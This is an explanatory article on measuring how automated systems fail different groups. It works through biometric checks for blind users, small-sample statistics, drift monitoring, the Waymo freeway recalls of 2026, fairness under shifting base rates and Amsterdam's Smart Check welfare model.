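Teams have to recruit deliberately for rare traits. If one customer in 1,000 has a condition, a bank would have to invite about 430,000 customers at random to find 430 who have it, even if everyone agreed to take part. Patient groups, clinics and disability organisations can reach people with the condition directly. People who join through such groups may be more practised with technology, or have had more trouble with it, than others with the condition, so the team should record how it found each participant. Participants should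 use their own phones at home where possible, because a researcher who adjusts the lamp or straightens the phone may remove a problem that customers would meet.

### Counting every stage at which a person can fail

A biometric system, which identifies people by their bodies or voices, can fail before it compares anything. In a failure-to-acquire, it gets no usable sample, for instance because the picture is blurred or shows half a face. In a false rejection, it gets a usable sample from the right person but wrongly decides that the sample does not match. Brown (2026) points out in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test* that even a highly accurate system is inaccessible if users cannot provide a usable sample or recover on their own after a failure.

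Suppose the bank tests its check on 1,000 sighted and 200 blind applicants, all genuine, and counts each person once, after they have made as many attempts as they want.

| | Sighted | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Started the application | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reached the camera screen | 980 | 170 |
| Produced a usable photograph | 970 | 97 |
| Matched their identity document | 960 | 96 |
| Failure-to-acquire | 10/980 = 1% | 73/170 = 43% |
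| False rejection | 10/970 = 1% | 1/97 = 1% |
| Completed the check | 96% | 48% |

The matching software wrongly rejects about 1 per cent of each group, so its supplier could truthfully call it equally accurate for both. Yet 104 blind applicants fail to complete the check, and the software rejects only one of them. The other 103 never reach a decision, so a count of wrong decisions omits them.

The share of applicants who succeed is the product of the shares who pass each stage. For blind applicants this is 0.85 × 0.57 × 0.99 = 0.48. Perfect matching software would raise it only to 0.485, whereas spoken directions for aiming the camera might raise it much further.

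Biometric Update's *Dynamic device position key to usability of biometrics* describes a 29-participant study by the authentication company HYPR and the research organisation MITRE. Eye recognition was usable for more than 90 per cent of participants without a disability, but nearly half of those with vision loss could not complete it. Over a third of those with vision loss could not complete palm recognition. The study found that the position of the device was key, which suggests that the difficulty lay more in obtaining a sample than in matching it.

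Teams need to count how many people fail, as well as how many attempts fail. Suppose 10 per cent of first attempts fail. If the failures are random, only one person in 1,000 will fail three times in a row, so allowing three attempts almost solves the problem. If the failures come from something lasting, such as a tremor, the same people will fail every time and 10 per cent will remain shut out. The failure rate for first attempts is the same in both cases, so teams can tell them apart only by linking each person's attempts.

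### What a small test can rule out

Suppose the bank adds spoken directions, and 30 blind people then try the check without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the results are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. If the true rate were 10 per cent, 30 tests would still produce no failures about 4 per cent of the time.

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it works for all 30 people tested is (1 − p)^30. Statisticians usually rule out rates that make this chance less than 5 per cent, and solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 9.5 per cent. For n clean tests, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A true rate of 5 or 8 per cent therefore remains quite possible after 30 clean tests, and ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes about 300. If the system fails for one of the 30 people, the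 upper limit rises to about 15 per cent.

The rule needs 30 different people. One person who succeeds 30 times shows only that the system works for that person.

Comparing two groups takes many more. To tell a failure rate p1 from a rate p2, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the groups' true rates were equal, the test would wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so if the true rates were p1 and p2, the test would detect the difference four times in five. For rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

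With only 50 people in each group, a test would miss that difference more than four times in five. A supplier who reports "no significant difference" from such a test has learned very little, so a buyer should ask for the number of people and failures in each group.

The bank needs fewer participants if it already knows from tens of thousands of applications that 5 per cent of sighted customers fail. It can then detect a 10 per cent failure rate among blind customers with about 185 blind participants. Large differences also take fewer people to detect. Telling 5 per cent from 20 per cent takes about 70 people per group, and telling 5 per cent from 50 per cent takes about a dozen, although the formula is rough at that size. This is why the HYPR and MITRE study could find a serious problem with 29 participants, though it could not reliably establish whether eye or palm recognition was worse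 for people with vision loss.

### When a group is too small for statistics

For some conditions, a company could recruit every willing person in a city and still have fewer than ten participants, but it can learn a lot from them.

In a case study, a researcher follows one person through the whole service and records where they hesitate, what they try next and whether anyone helps. One case cannot give a failure rate, but sometimes the cause of a failure makes a rate unnecessary. Anyone who cannot blink, for example, will fail a compulsory blink test every time.

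In a stress test, testers change one thing at a time, for example by dimming the light, lowering the camera or shortening the time limit, and record when the check stops working. They can do this without recruiting anyone with a rare condition. If the check fails when a tester's hand shakes slightly, it will probably fail people with a tremor. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because testers imitate a condition poorly and vary only what they have thought of.

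An individual trial tests whether the system works for one person who will have to depend on it. Suppose an employer wants a worker with a speech impairment to use voice-controlled software. The worker could speak the same 20 commands on each of five days, including at the end of a shift. The 100 results would give a fair estimate of how well the software works for that worker, though not for anyone else. The employer and the worker should agree beforehand on how many errors are too many, and the worker should keep the old equipment until the trial is over.

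### What the records after launch leave out

Once a system is in use, an organisation collects far more evidence than any test can provide, but each set of records leaves out some of the people the organisation is trying to find.

| Record | What it can reveal | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | A group that grows, shrinks or vanishes | People who never start, and groups whose trait nobody records |
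| Abandoned attempts | The step at which people give up | People who have heard that it doesn't work and stay away |
| Repeated retries | Difficulty hidden behind eventual success | People who leave after one failure |
| Complaints | Causes that nobody thought to measure | People who do not know about the error, blame themselves or cannot use the complaint form |
| Incident reports | Serious or strange events | People harmed in ways that staff regard as normal or never see |

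Complaints are a poor way to compare how often a system fails different groups, because some groups may complain more readily than others. The bank's check could fail 100 customers in each of two groups but draw 20 complaints from one and only five from the other. Complaints are much more useful for finding problems to investigate. If a single customer describes a step that nobody with their condition could complete, the bank has good reason to test that step even if no one else complains.

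People abandon applications for many reasons, including interruptions and better offers elsewhere. The bank can narrow these down by comparing how often different groups of customers leave at each step. If 3 per cent of all customers leave at the camera screen, but 30 per cent of those who chose audio instructions do, the camera is a likely cause. The bank could then telephone a random sample of the people who left and ask why, provided it collects phone numbers before the photograph.

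When people drop out, their absence can also distort the evidence about those who remain. For example, two groups of benefit claimants might each submit 1,000 claims, 50 of them dishonest. The agency asks for extra documents that are hard for one group to obtain, and half of that group's honest claimants give up. The agency's records now contain 525 claims from that group, 50 of them dishonest. The group's fraud rate appears to be 9.5 per cent, against 5 per cent in the other group, although the two groups were equally honest.

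Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed when missing people make a comparison between groups invalid. They considered an ideal model that knows each person's group and predicts as well as the data allow. If people are missing only because of their group or only because of their recorded characteristics, the model's predictions still hold for the whole population. If the outcome also affects who is missing, as honesty does in the benefits example, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether this has happened, so somebody has to find out why people left.

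### The population stability index

Many organisations monitor the mix of inputs with the population stability index, a measure from credit scoring. For each category, an analyst subtracts the old share from the new one, multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and adds up the answers:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share)

By custom, analysts treat a total below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. Suppose the share of the bank's customers who use audio instructions grows from 10 to 20 per cent.

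| | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio instructions | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 × ln(2) = 0.069 |
| Everyone else | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 × ln(0.889) = 0.012 |
| Index | | | 0.081 |

The group has doubled, but the index stays below the alert level. If the check fails 30 per cent of customers in this group and 2 per cent of other customers, the overall failure rate has risen from 4.8 to 7.6 per cent.

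The index is even less sensitive to smaller groups. A group that grows from 1 to 5 per cent of users produces an index of only 0.066, whereas one that grows from 50 to 66 per cent produces 0.106, which is high enough to trigger an alert. The formula weights each group's relative growth by the change in its share of all users, so a large relative change in a small group adds little.

The index also can't handle a group that disappears entirely, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Analysts often replace the zero with a small number. If they use 0.01 per cent, losing a group that made up 1 per cent of users gives an index of only about 0.05, even though a software update may have locked the whole group out.

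In small samples, the index has the opposite fault. If an analyst compares two months with 100 users each, divided among ten equally common categories, the index averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed.

A separate alert for each small group works better. The bank could investigate whenever a group's share rises or falls by half, as long as the change involves enough people, say 20, to be more than chance. These alerts depend on recording the trait that defines the group, so they cannot replace talking to people who complain or leave.

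### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Some situations are so rare that even a careful test will probably miss them. A test of 10,000 trips has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a situation that arises once in 100,000 trips. In January 2026 Waymo was providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week, enough to meet such a situation four or five times a week on average.

On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and that they felt "utterly helpless". Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled more than 3,800 cars, as Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands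 of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. By the end of July Waymo had updated the software and was about to return to freeways around San Francisco.

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, in early November three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

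On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present, despite the corrective measures taken after May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the other states where it offered them, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

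Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. It still had no final fix on 30 November, and Waymo was temporarily keeping its driverless cars off freeways. The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, but has set no timetable. The other recall concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

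Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Its safety page reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo made this comparison itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles.

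These figures are consistent with a serious problem at closed lanes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers excludes freeways, so the 82 per cent reduction is not evidence about freeway driving. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so a count of injury crashes would omit all of them. Eleven incidents without a collision offer little reassurance, because by the calculation for small tests they are compatible with a collision in as many as 24 per cent of such incidents. Cars that enter the same closure together are also not independent tests, which weakens the evidence further.

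Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". To judge that claim, the DMV would need to know how many closed lanes the cars encountered and how many they handled correctly, which total miles driven does not show. It would also need reports from road crews and police. The workers behind the cones are most at risk, but they are not Waymo's customers, so rider complaints would not include theirs.

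The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is also examining whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. A team that repairs a failure of this kind should test the repair on different versions of the situation, not just a replay of the original incident. For closed lanes, that would include a ramp with a sign but no cones, a line of cones with several missing, and a patrol car that blocks the road before anyone has put out cones.

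## Checking whether equal treatment carries over to real use

A system can pass a fairness test before launch and treat groups differently a year later, even if nobody has changed the software. Suppose a benefits agency's system flags 80 per cent of the claims it should flag and 10 per cent of those it should not, in each of two groups. The base rate, meaning the share of claims that deserve a flag, is at first 10 per cent in both groups, but later doubles to 20 per cent in group 2.

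| Per 1,000 claims | Either group at first | Group 2 later |
|---|---|---|
| Should be flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate | 17% | 24% |
| False discovery rate | 90/170 = 53% | 80/240 = 33% |

Error rates are still equal across groups, so equalised odds still hold, but the system now flags group 2 more often, and a flag there is much more likely to be right. An auditor who had approved the system for its equal flag rates would have to withdraw the approval, though approval based on equal error rates could stand.

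### Which measures survive a change in base rates

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out which fairness criteria still hold after this kind of change. They assume label shift within each group, meaning that the base rate, P(Y = 1|A), may change but P(X|Y, A) does not. In the benefits example, the assumption requires that honest claimants in group 2 submit the same mix of files as before, and that dishonest ones do too.

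Under that assumption, they prove that each group's true and false positive rates stay the same at any fixed threshold. A score depends only on what is in the file and perhaps on the group. If honest claimants' files have the same distribution as before, so do their scores, and the same share of them is above the threshold. Equalised odds therefore carry over exactly from the test to real use.

Equal flag rates do not carry over, because the flag rate depends on the base rate π:

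flag rate = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

In the example, raising the base rate by one percentage point raises the flag rate by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier cannot have equal flag rates across groups under two different sets of base rates unless the changes in the groups offset each other exactly. When both groups have the same error rates, as here, the changes offset only if both base rates move by the same amount. The false discovery rate also depends on π, so it too can become unequal when base rates change.

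The paper's simulations agree closely with its formulas. The gap in error rates stayed near 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the gap in flag rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. But the simulations used shifts constructed to satisfy the paper's assumption, so the agreement confirms the algebra but is not evidence that real populations behave this way.

They also tested a repair for organisations that must keep flag rates equal. It estimates the new base rates, corrects the scores, and gives each group its own threshold. In one simulation the gap in flag rates fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but accuracy fell from 82.7 to about 81 per cent and the gap in error rates rose from 0.029 to about 0.15. Separate thresholds without the correction cut the gap in flag rates to 0.023, so most of the reduction came from the thresholds.

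The assumption fails when the mix of cases within a group changes as well as their number. For example, a system might catch 95 per cent of claims with undeclared savings but only 65 per cent of claims with a false address. If the two types are equally common, its true positive rate is 80 per cent. If false addresses rise to 90 per cent of the bad claims in group 2, that group's rate falls to 68 per cent, even though the system still catches each type at the same rate as before.

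A redesigned form or a change in what investigators count as an error can also break the assumption. The guarantee also does not cover an agency that always investigates the 500 highest scores, because its threshold moves whenever the mix of claims changes. The groups' error rates may then change by different amounts.

An agency that trusts the assumption can estimate a new base rate without investigating anyone, by rearranging the formula:

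π = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

When the flag rate in group 2 reaches 24 per cent, the formula gives a base rate of 0.14/0.7, or 20 per cent. But suppose the base rate never changed, and a confusing new form instead raised the false positive rate in group 2 from 10 to about 18 per cent. The flag rate would again be 24 per cent, so the formula would give the same result. The agency would conclude that bad claims had doubled in group 2, when its system had become much more likely to flag honest claims. To tell these explanations apart, the agency would have to check a random sample of claims, including some that the system did not flag.

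### Bounding the damage in advance

Before launch, an organisation can ask how unequally its system could treat groups if the population changes. The available methods require different assumptions about the change.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) calculates the largest gap in treatment between groups that can arise if the shift stays within a stated size. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train models that should stay fair when the mix of people changes. Other researchers measure the shift with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change to people's records that would turn one population into another.

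| Method | What the auditor must assume | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded shift (Chen and colleagues) | The type of shift and its maximum size | The gap between groups stays below a calculated limit | The limit may be too wide to be useful |
| Demographic shift (Giguere and colleagues) | Only the mix of some trait changes, and the new mix is known or lies within a known range | With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the method will not return a model that breaks the fairness limit after the shift | It needs more data and may return no model at all |
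| Wasserstein audit | The real population lies within a chosen distance of the test data | The gap is no worse than the worst one within that distance | The result is often pessimistic, and the distance is hard to choose |

For label shift, an auditor can use the flag-rate formula to bound the gap between two groups' flag rates. If the true positive rate is 80 per cent, the false positive rate is 10 per cent and neither group's base rate moves by more than 10 points, neither flag rate can move by more than 7 points. Groups that start with equal flag rates can therefore end up at most 14 points apart, which happens if one base rate rises by 10 points and the other falls by 10. Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real data and found that they could estimate the bounds even when the assumptions held only partly.

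The method of Giguere and colleagues suits changes an organisation can foresee, such as an ageing population. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest young women, 15 per cent of honest older women, and 9 per cent of honest men of any age. If half the honest women are older, their overall rate is 10 per cent, one point above the men's. If 80 per cent are older, it is 13 per cent, four points above. An agency that expects the older share to be between 50 and 80 per cent would have to plan for the four-point gap, plus an allowance for sampling error. If the method cannot find a model that passes, it returns none, which is inconvenient but much better than wrongly assuring the agency that a model is fair.

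Auditors can run a Wasserstein audit without predicting what kind of change will happen, but they have to allow for very unlucky changes. Suppose a system's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it flags everyone at 0.5 or above. Raising every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to the threshold adds 10 percentage points to the flag rate but only 0.005 to the average score. An auditor who allows a distance of 0.005 in each group must therefore accept that the gap between the two groups' flag rates could grow by 20 points if one group's scores rise and the other's fall. Few real populations would shift so precisely around the threshold.

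None of these guarantees holds if the shift is larger than the auditor allowed for. In Amsterdam, more than half of the cases in a welfare model's training data were positive, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. A bound that allowed for a change of 10 percentage points would not have covered that model.

### What causes a gap between groups

A correction can also fail outside the setting where the developers tested it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied chest X-ray classifiers using six collections of images. The classifiers inferred patients' demographic traits from the images and used them as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Removing the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on patients from the hospital that supplied the training images, but the models with the smallest gaps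 there often did not have the smallest gaps on images from other hospitals. Hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and how their doctors label images, so a result that covers only changes in base rates offers little protection. A hospital that buys such a system has to test for these gaps again on its own patients.

A gap between groups can arise without shortcuts, when the groups differ in their mix of cases. Suppose a benefits system wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claimants with simple files and 25 per cent of those with complicated files, whichever group they belong to. If 80 per cent of honest claimants in group 1 have simple files but only 40 per cent in group 2 do, the false positive rates are 9 per cent for group 1 and 17 per cent for group 2. The system treats similar files alike, and hiding each claimant's group from it would not change these rates.

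That does not make the gap acceptable. If people in group 2 have complicated files because they have insecure tenancies and move often, the agency may decide to stop treating frequent changes of address as suspicious. But it can choose a sensible remedy only after comparing similar files across the groups.

When a model selects one group more often than another, a random sample can rule out the explanation that the group makes more errors. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes a model that Sweden's social security agency used to select benefit applicants for investigation. Random checks showed that women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. A higher error rate therefore does not explain the difference, but the comparison does not reveal which features of the applications led the model to select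 women.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model is unusually well documented. The city gave the model and its code to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

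Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) traces the city's Smart Check project back to 2019. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and be right more often. Officials also wanted to avoid another case like the national childcare benefits scandal.

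Smart Check used 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits, and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

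The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the model could learn their prejudices. It also reports that the city admitted staff interpreted the label "investigation worthy" subjectively.

The city chose the false positive share as its main measure of fairness. This is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group, whereas the false positive rate divides by only those who should not be flagged. The city wanted each group to carry an equal share of the burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the model's efficiency.

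The false positive share is also more practical to audit than the false positive rate, because an auditor can calculate it by checking only the flagged cases. But it depends on the base rate, so Amsterdam could not expect equal shares in testing to stay equal if base rates changed.

### The first model

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

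Lighthouse Reports published these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows follow from the others.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% |

The model's false positive rate was clearly higher for non-Dutch applicants, but its false discovery rate appears to have been higher for Dutch applicants.

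The base rates explain the conflict. For each correct flag, the number of wrong ones is

(false positive rate / true positive rate) × (1 − π)/π

The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is 0.58 × 1.13 = 0.66 for Dutch applicants and 0.74 × 0.67 = 0.50 for non-Dutch applicants. The first factor is higher for non-Dutch applicants because the model was worse at telling good applications from bad ones in that group. But a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right, because the group had a higher rate of recorded problems. At the Dutch base rate of 47 per cent, about 45 per cent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 40 per cent for Dutch applicants.

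These are recorded base rates, and the true ones may differ. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the data would count some wrong flags as correct. The false discovery rate for that group would then be too low, and the model would look more reliable than it was.

### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the bias against migrants, the city gave some training cases more influence than others. In the standard form of this method, a case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and outcome that there would be if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose 400 of 1,000 Western applicants and 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants in the data are investigation-worthy. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 500 investigation-worthy applicants and 500 others.

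| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 500/400 = 1.25 | 500/600 = 0.83 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 500/600 = 0.83 | 500/400 = 1.25 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 50 per cent, so features that reveal nationality are less useful to the model for prediction. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions, and in testing they left Western and non-Western applicants with almost the same false positive share.

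Reweighting does not correct wrong labels. It gives less weight in training to non-Western applicants whom investigators faulted, whether rightly or wrongly. It also helps only the groups that the designers choose. Amsterdam did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the gap grew after reweighting. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned the city that combined groups, such as women with a migration background, could still face unnoticed discrimination.

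Reweighting also widened the gap in the false discovery rate. If base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot be equal on every measure at once, but Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. A model with better information can narrow several gaps together, since a model that made no mistakes would have equal error rates and no false discoveries in any group.

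### What a score of 0.56 meant

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on live applications. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26 per cent), according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling. Staff then worked through a checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to an enforcement specialist. Applicants could opt out of the scoring, but none did.

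Caseworkers had previously flagged only about 7 per cent, although that figure refers to welfare recipients as a whole and may not be directly comparable. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose half the training cases were positive and the scores were well calibrated for them, so that 56 per cent of cases with a score of 0.56 really were positive. The odds at that score were then 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only the base rate changes, from 50 to 7 per cent, these odds are multiplied by 0.07/0.93:

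1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 to 1 are a probability of about 9 per cent, so roughly ten live applications at the threshold would have been in order for each one that was not. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to keep its original meaning of a 56 per cent chance.

The 7 per cent is the share of people caseworkers flagged, so the true base rate may differ. If only half of those people had made a real error and caseworkers missed nobody, the base rate would be 3.5 per cent, and a score of 0.56 would mean about a 4 per cent chance of a real error. Reweighting could also have distorted the calibration. These calculations therefore show roughly how far off the threshold was, but cannot be used to set an exact replacement.

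### The reversal in the pilot

In the pilot, the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both differences were in the opposite direction in the first model.

The fall in base rates probably does not explain the reversal for nationality. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by (1 − π), where π is the base rate. If reweighting made this share equal on data with base rates of 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, the false positive rate must have been about 31 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants, because fewer of them had applications in order. If both base rates then fell to 7 per cent and nothing else changed, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 31 per cent more often than Dutch ones. In the pilot,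 it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, so something else must have contributed, such as a change in the applications or in how staff judged them, or chance.

The pilot's totals allow a rough check of whether chance could explain the difference in wrong flags between women and men. Suppose half the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22 per cent difference would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. If the model were equally likely to flag either sex wrongly, a difference at least this large would arise about 13 per cent of the time.

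The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if about 314 or more of the 408 flags (77 per cent) were wrong, or even more if the split between women and men was very uneven. That many could have been wrong, because the first model's error rates and a base rate of 7 per cent would make about nine flags in ten wrong. But Lighthouse Reports found that a flag was about as likely to lead to a real problem as it was under the caseworkers' process, in which more than half of investigations found nothing. The totals are therefore not enough to show whether the reversal for women and men was more than chance. An exact test would use the counts for each group, which Lighthouse Reports says it has published with its code.

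Such a test should also allow for the number of comparisons. The city supplied results for eight ways of dividing the applicants by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. Even if the model treated everyone equally, eight independent comparisons would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one statistically significant difference at the 5 per cent level. The age groups overlap, so the real chance is somewhat lower.

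Accounts of the pilot also differ on how well the model worked. Çapkurt reports that it selected applications more effectively than the manual process, an important aim of the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found hardly any improvement. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection. If it had, the city could compare the model's selections only with earlier caseworker decisions, not with any from the same months.

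The city's public description of Smart Check does not reflect the pilot's results. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, marks it as out of use. But the September 2025 version still lists as an advantage that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive traits. That result came from testing, and the pilot's results had superseded it nearly two years earlier.

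### The caseworkers' biases and the decision to stop

Before the pilot, the city had also measured bias in its caseworkers' selections, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with software. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals, and its errors were larger overall for vulnerable groups, so automation would have changed both who bore the burden of errors and how large that burden was.

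The pilot's errors were in the same direction as the caseworkers'. This may be a coincidence, but staff decided which of the model's flags were wrong, so their judgements could have affected the result. To check this, the city could have asked several people to judge the same files without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later argued that he could not have justified continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

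Some critics thought the city should never have started. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart thought that judging people by patterns in other people's past behaviour was illegitimate, however well the system was tested. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked whether the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

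Others objected to what replaced the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, called stopping "a decision to go back to the analog process", which had biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so.

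The decision to stop was reasonable even if the reversal was partly chance. The model was meant to reduce investigations but flagged a quarter of applications, and nobody could explain why its errors had changed direction. The city's stated reason, that it could not rule out bias with certainty, is less convincing, because the caseworkers would have failed that standard too. As Çapkurt points out, nobody can ever meet it, so the question is how much bias is acceptable.

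De Koning's extra year of testing need not have put applicants at risk. Caseworkers could have kept making the selections while the model scored the same applications in the background, as it had in the earlier test. Experts could then have re-examined a random sample of flagged and unflagged files to measure the errors of both the caseworkers and the model. The results would also have given the city a basis for correcting its caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

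## Testing chatbots and AI agents, which have no fixed list of uses

A bank can list who should be able to use its identity check. Listing a chatbot's uses is harder, because people bring it tax questions, symptoms, poems and disputes with landlords, in any language and spelling. Testers therefore need a way to choose unfamiliar cases without a complete list of uses, and a way to tell whether an answer is worse because of who seems to be asking.

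### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet

A large language model learns to predict text by training on much of the public internet. Developers seldom publish that text, and even they cannot easily tell whether its trillions of words include something close to a given question. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors, so that any typo would be new to it, but hardly anyone could do the same with a commercial chatbot.

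Developers also train models in stages, first on general text and then on a much narrower set of conversations and ratings, which shape when the model refuses and what tone it takes. A message in rural slang might resemble plenty of the general text but almost none of the later conversations.

Testers can choose cases without seeing a model's training data, for example by using languages and dialects known to be rare in it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major training collections. Testers can also write conversations unlike the ones that probably shaped the model's behaviour, such as long, misspelled or angry ones. For AI agents, which take actions through software, they can look for settings that nobody has tested.

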